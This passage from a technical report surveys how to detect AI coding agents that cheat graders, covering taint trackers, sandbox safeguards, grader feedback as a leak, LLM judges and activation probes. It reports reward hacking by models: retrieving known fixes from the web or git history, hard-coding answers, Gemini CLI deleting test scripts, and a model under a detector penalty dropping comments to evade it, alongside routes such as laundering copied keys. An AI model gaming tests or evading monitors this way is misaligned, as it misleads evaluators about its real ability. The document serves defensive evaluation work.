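Kwon and colleagues report no false warnings from LDX in their tests. Two conventional taint trackers found only 31.47% and 20% of the leaks and attacks that LDX detected. Those percentages count only cases LDX found, so they don't show how many it missed. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that LDX can miss information passed through timing or file metadata. LDX can also raise false alarms if a program prints memory addresses or if the program's threads interfere with one another.

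They also distinguish *strong causality*, where any change to the source changes the output, from *weak causality*, where many source values give the same output. They consider weak causality very difficult for an attacker to exploit, though it may be enough to reveal a short answer.

| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| TightLip | Under 5% more time in most transfer tests, 30% at most |
| Secure multi-execution, one run after the other | About twice the time or more in most benchmarks, with little extra memory |
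| Secure multi-execution, both runs at once | 2% to 25% more time and 50% to 100% more memory |
| LDX | 6.08% more time on average, using a second processor |

The low figures for parallel runs measure waiting time, not total work. In a later paper, Kwon, Wang and colleagues call LDX's doubling of processor time and memory a drawback. If a grader keeps all its processors busy, each extra run would add nearly its full running time to the grading. The grader can avoid much of this extra work by testing only submissions that passed, since a copied answer matters much less if it earned no marks.

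### Keeping the key away from the submission

The simplest way to isolate an answer key is to keep it on the grader's side and send the submission only the test inputs. The submission returns its outputs, and the grader compares them with the key outside the sandbox. This is harder when the grader has to inspect a whole project in the place where the agent worked.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind with 60 software-engineering tasks. Its answer key is a hidden *rubric*, a list of criteria for each task. A language model grades the work by reading the agent's log and running the code inside the agent's own container, so the rubric has to enter the container too.

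| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The repository has no history beyond the starting commit | Reading a later fix from the project's history |
| The agent can connect only to the service that runs its model | Looking up the fix on the web |
| The rubric arrives only after the agent's turn ends | Reading the criteria while working |
| The system stops processes the agent left running | A leftover program reading the rubric or interfering with the grader |
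| The grader ignores instruction files left in the project | The agent influencing its grade through those files |
| The system takes the grade directly from the grader's output | The agent forging a grade in a file |

The order of the third and fourth safeguards matters because withholding the rubric until the agent finishes would achieve little if a program it started were still running when the rubric arrived. Heiner and colleagues stop leftover processes before grading, again after the automated checks, and again when the grader finishes. They also record signs of tampering, such as a score file that existed before grading or a starting commit dated after the container started. But they don't report how often any of these safeguards stopped an attempt to cheat, so their list is better evidence that the safeguards are well designed than that they work.

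Grading in a separate environment, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, avoids the problem of leftover processes. The Beam team still had a model examine passing submissions, and gave successful hacks no reward. Inspection remains useful because isolation cannot prevent a submission from exploiting a weak test.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, July 2026) reports how much access to known fixes could affect a benchmark score. Jain works at Cursor, which makes coding tools and sells its own coding model, Composer. Its audit covered 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs. An auditing agent read each run without knowing whether it had passed.

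The auditor concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's later history in 9%. In one case from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent couldn't reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing tool, because the sandbox contained a newer version. It inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug, so it searched for the fix.

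Cursor then reran the benchmark with stricter isolation. It replaced the project's history with a single commit and restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked network access except for downloads from approved package registries.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Score with ordinary access | Score with strict isolation | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
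| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

Cursor benefits if a rival's score looks inflated, which is a reason for caution. But its own model, Composer, lost more points than Opus did, and Jain says Cursor does not consider Composer's ordinary score reliable. Jain gives no measure of the auditor's accuracy, which is a more serious weakness. The fall in scores does not depend on the auditor, so it is stronger evidence that access mattered.

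Opus could probably have solved many of the tasks without the fixes it retrieved, so the 63% figure does not measure how much of its score was undeserved. If the figure applies to the runs behind the 87.1% score, Opus retrieved fixes for about 55 in every 100 tasks and solved them, but its score fell by only 14 points under isolation, so it could probably solve about 40 of those 55 without the known fix. This estimate is rough because the stricter rules also blocked honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

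The size of the problem also depends on the setup. The sandbox images that Cursor used predated a change to SWE-bench that removed later commits, and models tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. On SWE-bench Multilingual, isolation lowered the same Opus model's score by 9.1 points, but the scores for the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 settings that Jain lists fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points.

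A false key would not have helped with most of these runs, because an evaluator cannot replace a fix on a public website. Blocking the website works, but approved package registries could still contain a later release with the fix. Isolation also can't remove a fix that the model remembers from training, and it is unsuitable for tasks meant to test how well an agent uses the web or a project's history.

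### Comparing a lenient grader with a strict one

Cursor's comparison measured the effect of isolation by running the same benchmark under loose and strict conditions. An evaluator can make a similar comparison for a single finished program by grading it twice. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately weak grader and a stricter one for this.

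The lenient grader ran a standard Python testing tool in the same folder as the submitted files. It relied on the program's exit status, the submission's own rules for whether two values were equal, and any test configuration the submission supplied. A submission could pass by interfering with any of these. The strict grader called the submitted function in an isolated process without the testing tool, converted the returned values to text in a standard form, and compared that text with the expected answers.

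The researchers trained four open-weight models, rewarding them for passing the lenient grader. They used the strict grader only for auditing. In all four models, the lenient pass rate rose above the strict one, and known ways of manipulating the grader accounted for most of the gap.

A submission that passes the lenient grader and fails the strict one is suspicious, but the strict grader may have rejected it for an unrelated reason, such as the format of a returned value. Hu and colleagues therefore counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if code inspection also found a known form of manipulation. This rule makes false accusations less likely but misses manipulation that the inspection does not detect.

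Passing both graders doesn't prove honesty either. For two of the models, the strict passes came mainly from programs with hard-coded test answers. A program that copies the true answer key would also pass both graders if it could read the key under both.

To catch that kind of copying, the strict grader has to keep the true key where the submission can't read it. It can leave a false key within the submission's reach and compare the output with the true one. A program that copies the false key then fails, while a correct honest program passes. The evaluator still has to inspect the failures, because a program that looks for a file in the wrong place or runs out of time will also fail.

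### What the grader's replies reveal

The grader's replies depend on the answer key, even if no program can read the key. A pass-or-fail reply, like a two-way branch, reveals at most one bit, so n replies reveal at most n bits.

Most replies reveal much less than this limit. In principle 16 replies could convey the prime count, but an ordinary "wrong" rules out only the number submitted, so guessing blindly could take tens of thousands of attempts. If each reply also indicated whether the guess was too high or too low, the submitter could halve the range each time and find the answer in at most 16 guesses.

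More detailed feedback raises the limit. The table shows what a grader with 100 tests can reveal after each submission.

| Reply | Possible replies | Most bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole submission | 2 | 1 |
| Number of tests passed | 101 | 6.7 |
| Result of every test | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |

If all 100 tests have yes-or-no answers, the individual results of a submission that answers yes every time will reveal the entire key. Reporting a crash separately from a wrong answer also adds information, because each test then has three possible results instead of two.

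Rewards in reinforcement learning are replies too. A model that attempts the same task 16 times in each of 20 rounds receives 320 rewards. With pass-or-fail grading, these could in principle convey 320 bits about the key, although training uses rewards far less efficiently than a deliberate search would. The model could then learn to write the answer directly, without opening a file that contains it.

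Changing the key is a poor test for leaks through the grader's replies, because an honest agent that learns its program failed will revise it, and its final submission will then also depend on the key. An evaluator can limit how many replies the agent receives and how much each one reveals. The sudo L7 benchmark grades each attempt only after the agent has finished, so the agent receives no reply it could use in that attempt. Training requires feedback, so during training the evaluator should keep some tests whose results never affect the reward and use them to check whether the model has learned the task or only the answers.

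## Testing a detector and reading its verdict

Some graders can't isolate the answer key or create a plausible fake, so a taint tracker may be one of the few checks available. The published results for Shar and TaintDroid cover other kinds of software, so an evaluator has to test the tracker on programs for which the correct verdict is already known.

### Building a test suite

*Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025) counts a set of taint tests as suitable if it is public and gives a source, a sink and the correct outcome for each test. The only such set it reports for Python is incomplete. Java has Securibench Micro, which *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (2025) describes as 122 small web programs with flows marked in the code as benign or problematic.

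Developers of run-time trackers have had even fewer tests to use. *ARTist* (2016) describes an Android tracker whose developers found no standard test suite for such tools. They used DroidBench, a set of small applications written for static analysers, but left out its implicit-flow tests because their prototype did not cover implicit flow. An omitted test can't lower a detection rate, so anyone reading a published rate should first check which tests the developers ran.

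The expected outcome also has to specify the source and the sink. Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) point out in *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* that DroidBench mostly gave only the number of leaks in each application, so a tool could miss the real leak, report a false one and get full credit. One entry listed a leak in an application that had none. Pauck and colleagues defined the expected flows precisely and reran six tools on 265 applications. Four of the tools did not meet at least one claim about their features or accuracy.

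An evaluator could begin with a suite like this one, based on the prime-counting task:

| Kind of program | Test case | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | Submits the contents of expected.txt | Alarm |
| String splitting | Splits a file of answers into lines and submits one | Alarm |
| Native operation | Converts the stored answer with a library function | Alarm |
| Storage | Saves the answer in another file and reads it back | Alarm |
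| Control dependence | Converts the stored answer one digit at a time | Alarm |
| Honest work | Counts the primes | Clean |
| Honest work near the key | Uses the input from a record that also holds the answer | Clean |

Each copying program needs a counterpart that does the same operations on unmarked data. Without these counterparts, a tracker that labelled everything would get a perfect score. If the tracker does not follow control dependence, the evaluator should still run the control-dependence test and record the miss, so that anyone who later reads a clean verdict knows it does not rule out copying by that route. The plain-copy test is worth repeating before every batch of submissions, as a control like those in the ScrubDroid experiment.

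The results should stay separate for each kind of case. Suppose a tracker catches 95% of plain copying and 5% of laundered copying. It would average 86% on a suite with nine plain cases for every laundered one, but 50% on an evenly divided suite. *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking* uses *Youden's J*, which is the share of bad cases flagged minus the share of good cases flagged. A detector that flagged cases at random would score about 0. If this tracker also flags 2% of honest programs, its J is 0.93 for plain copying and 0.03 for laundered copying.

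Handwritten tests show which operations a tracker can handle, but not how often it raises false alarms. To estimate that rate, the evaluator needs a random sample of real submissions that a reviewer has judged honest. If the tracker flags none of 149, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 2% of such submissions.

### Proving that a rule leaves nothing out

Tests can expose a bad propagation rule, but a rule that passes them may still fail on an input nobody tried. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) describes a way to prove a rule correct. The paper deals with static analysis of Go programs, but its *taint flow models* do much the same job as Shar's rules for native operations. A model lists which inputs of a function can pass data to which outputs. It is *sound* if it includes every flow that can occur. Extra flows may cause false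 alarms but not misses.

A language model first proposes a taint flow model for the function. The checker then works out

must-not-flows = all possible flows − proposed flows,

and tries to prove that none of the must-not-flows can happen. In the researchers' example, a function receives a web request and a log, writes the request to the log, and returns either nothing or a fixed error message. The proposed model contains one flow, from the request to the log, which leaves three to rule out.

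| Must-not-flow | Why it cannot happen |
|---|---|
| Request to returned value | The function returns only constants |
| Log to returned value | The function returns only constants |
| Log to request | One helper function never receives the log, and the other never changes the request |

The checker doesn't have to follow data through the complicated code that parses the request, because the parser never receives the log and so can't put the log's contents into the request. Checking a model therefore takes much less work than building one by tracking every step.

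Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 97 models covering 2,535 functions in six codebases. The checker proved the models sound for 93% of the functions. For another 2%, it completed the proof but found features, such as unsafe memory access, that could invalidate the proof. It could not complete the proof for the remaining 5%. The models caused no additional false alarms when the researchers used them in a taint analysis.

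The 93% is an average, and the results behind it vary a lot. Two codebases supplied 2,503 of the functions, and in a third, a database called badger, only 4 of 11 functions had a proof free of such features. For more than 2,000 functions, the proposed model listed every possible flow, which leaves nothing to prove. Kishor and colleagues also assumed that existing models of Go's standard library were sound, because the library uses features their checker cannot handle. A grader would need proofs for the standard library most, since submissions call its functions all the time.

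The method leaves out implicit flows, and the researchers' own example contains one. The function in that example returns its error message only if the request has no body, so the message reveals that the body is missing. The checker still rules out any flow from the request to the returned value, because both possible values are constants. Shar's rule that clears the label from the result of startsWith might pass the checker for the same reason, if startsWith chooses between a constant true and a constant false. A model is "sound" here if it includes every explicit flow, so the evaluator still has to test separately for control dependence and implicit flow.

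### The chance of cheating after a clean verdict

The share of honest programs among alarms depends on how many submissions cheat. The value of a clean verdict also depends on how they cheat. Let p be the share of programs that cheat, m the share of those that the tracker misses, and f the share of honest programs it flags. After a clean verdict, the chance that a program cheated is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

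Suppose 10% of programs cheat. As in the earlier example, the tracker catches 95% of plain copying and 5% of laundered copying, and flags 2% of honest programs. If a share s of the cheating programs launder, then

m = 0.05(1 − s) + 0.95s.

| Cheating programs that launder | Alarms per 1,000 programs | Honest programs cleared | Cheating programs cleared | Chance of cheating after a clean verdict |
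|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | 882 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Half | 68 | 882 | 50 | 5.4% |
| All | 23 | 882 | 95 | 9.7% |

The chance that the program had cheated was 10% before the tracker ran. A clean verdict is strong evidence of honesty if no cheating program launders its data, but almost no evidence if they all do. It also gives less assurance when cheating is more common. If half of all programs cheated and half of those laundered, the chance that a program with a clean verdict had cheated would be 34%.

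The number of alarms isn't enough to determine which row of the table applies. The last row has 23 alarms, but there would also be 23 if only about three programs in 1,000 cheated and all of them copied plainly. Changed-key runs on a random sample of cleared programs could distinguish these cases. In a sample of 100, about five would be cheating if half of the cheating programs laundered, and probably one or none if no program did.

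### Held-out tests, file checks and judges

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors that use no labels. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with visible tests and a script to run them. The agents could read and edit both. The detectors were a set of up to ten held-back tests per problem, a record of edits to the test files, and language models that judged the finished code. The researchers then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

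Held-out tests produced many false alarms. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but only seven of them were reward hacking. Of the other seven, three were partial solutions that exploited patterns in the tests, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. The held-out tests also missed three other partial solutions, all from Claude Code, because they passed every test.

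The file check caught Google's Gemini CLI editing the test script once and deleting it five times. The deletions came after the program had passed its tests, so they did not improve the score.

The judges did much better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the comparison covered only 12 cases of reward hacking. GPT-5 also made four errors on nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the submissions that no detector had flagged, so a cheat that they all missed would probably not appear in the error counts.

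Judges look far less reliable in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them benign, and covers 54 kinds of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared sessions in groups. Macro F1 averages performance on the cheating and benign sessions, so these scores are not the share of cheats caught.

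The tasks probably explain most of the gap between the two studies. Contest programs are short, and the judge in *EVILGENIE* was given only the problem and the final code, while a session in TRACE has about 26 messages. Judges in TRACE sometimes cleared a session because the user had accepted the solution. When they did detect a cheat, they were fairly good at naming its type if it involved changing tests (scores of 0.6 to 0.95) but poor if it involved leaked information (0 to 0.4). Leaked information is the closest category to a copied answer key, so the better results from *EVILGENIE* may not apply to copied keys.

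### Reading the model's internal states

HACKTRACE, a detector built by Jiang and colleagues, uses the code-writing model's internal activations, which appear in neither the code nor the log. Probes like the one in the earlier monitor-penalty experiment score these activations while Qwen3-8B writes a program. The most accurate version that needs no second pass through the model combines the probe scores with features of the finished files. The researchers collected 173,561 coding sessions and tested HACKTRACE on problems that were not in its training data. Given one cheating and one honest attempt at the same problem, it ranked the cheating attempt higher 99.7% of the time on average. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest sessions, it caught 99% of the cheating ones.

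HACKTRACE learned to recognise attempts to cheat even when they failed. When the model could edit its tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats were usually worse than chance at recognising attempts, successful or not.

The labels came mostly from GPT-5.4, so HACKTRACE may have learned some of its mistakes. A human reviewer, assisted by a language model, checked 305 sessions and agreed with the labels 97% of the time. The prompts also told Qwen to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When Jiang and colleagues removed that phrase in the setting where Qwen could edit the tests, Qwen still cheated in 19.5% of sessions. In those sessions without the phrase, several versions of HACKTRACE caught 76% to 96% of the cheats but flagged 2.2% to 3.0% of honest sessions, at thresholds that had given a 1% false-positive rate across the full test set.

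A single threshold can therefore produce different false alarm rates in different settings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes setting a separate threshold for each judge in each environment, so that every judge flags 5% of the honest examples in a validation set. An evaluator could do the same for HACKTRACE, but only with access to the model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

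### Which errors are likely to be independent

A second detector is most useful if it catches the programs the tracker misses. None of these studies tested whether one does so on laundered copies of an answer key, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on how each detector works.

| Detector | Evidence | Likely overlap with the tracker's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Output on tests the agent has not seen | Low if the program cannot read the held-out answers, otherwise high |
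| File-edit check | Changes to the test files | High, because copying an answer need not change any file |
| Language-model judge | The meaning of the code or session | Moderate, because code that loses a label may look ordinary |
| HACKTRACE | Internal states and finished files | Probably low, but untested |

A program that reads visible answers while it runs will normally fail held-out tests, whether or not the answers kept their taint labels. If the program can also read the held-out answers, it can pass by copying them, so the tests don't help detect cheating.

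A judge that reads the code doesn't need a propagation rule to notice that a program opens the answer key, so it could catch a copy whose label disappeared when the program split a string. But if the program builds the file name while it runs, the code may not show which file it opens. A tracker would still label the data as soon as the program read it. Using both therefore works well against careless copying, but less well against code written to look like ordinary parsing.

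Adding a second judge gives less protection than adding a different kind of detector. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. Human reviewers then labelled a small set of cases. The judges had agreed on 23 of these, but in five of the 23 their shared verdict was wrong according to the human label. The reviewers deliberately chose mostly difficult cases, so this error rate does not apply to ordinary runs.

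A second detector helps less when its misses overlap with the tracker's. Suppose half of the cheating programs launder, as in the middle row of the clean-verdict table, and the second detector catches 80% of cheating programs and flags 2% of honest ones, independently of the tracker. If its misses are spread evenly across cheating programs and are independent of the tracker's, ten of every 1,000 programs cheat and pass both checks, and the chance of cheating after two clean verdicts is 1.1%. If all its misses are laundered copies, 19 cheat and pass both, and the chance is 2.2%.

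### Training penalty or audit

These calculations all assume that the programs being graded resemble those used to measure the detector. Training against a tracker can break that assumption by selecting for laundered copying. The chance that a program with a clean verdict had cheated would then rise from 0.6% towards 9.7%, even if the tracker still caught each kind of copying at the same rate.

Jiang and colleagues saw a simple detector fail in this way. It scored programs by the words and word pairs in them, and the researchers subtracted that score from Qwen's reward. At first, the detector ranked cheating programs above honest ones in 96% of comparisons. After 240 training steps, it did so in 14%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen was still cheating, but its cheating programs now contained very few comments, and the detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 of them. Cheating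 returned to 46% of the passing programs in training.

The same study also gives good evidence for penalties. Without one, 82–91% of Qwen's passing solutions cheated. A strong penalty from HACKTRACE cut that to 1–5% and raised honest passes from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. A detector that used 22 features of the code's structure and contents also kept working for 240 training steps. These results come from one small model trained for at most 360 steps, and the study did not test deliberate attacks on HACKTRACE. Still, together with the earlier monitor-penalty experiment on Qwen3-4B, they suggest that a penalty can do more good than harm if the model can't easily change what the detector measures.

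A taint tracker that follows only explicit flows is a poor basis for the penalty by that standard, since ordinary number parsing can remove the label. It seems better to keep such a tracker for audits and base the penalty on something else, such as HACKTRACE or a changed-key run. A version of HACKTRACE that was not used in the reward flagged 96% of the cheating programs that the word-based detector missed.

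Auditing lets plain copying spread faster, as in the toy calculation. Acting on alarms also creates some selection pressure, because a developer who repeatedly abandons training runs that set off the tracker and keeps the rest may end up with models whose copying it misses. This pressure is much weaker than that from a penalty on every program, but it builds up, so the developer should repeat the changed-key sample each time they use an audit to decide which model to keep.
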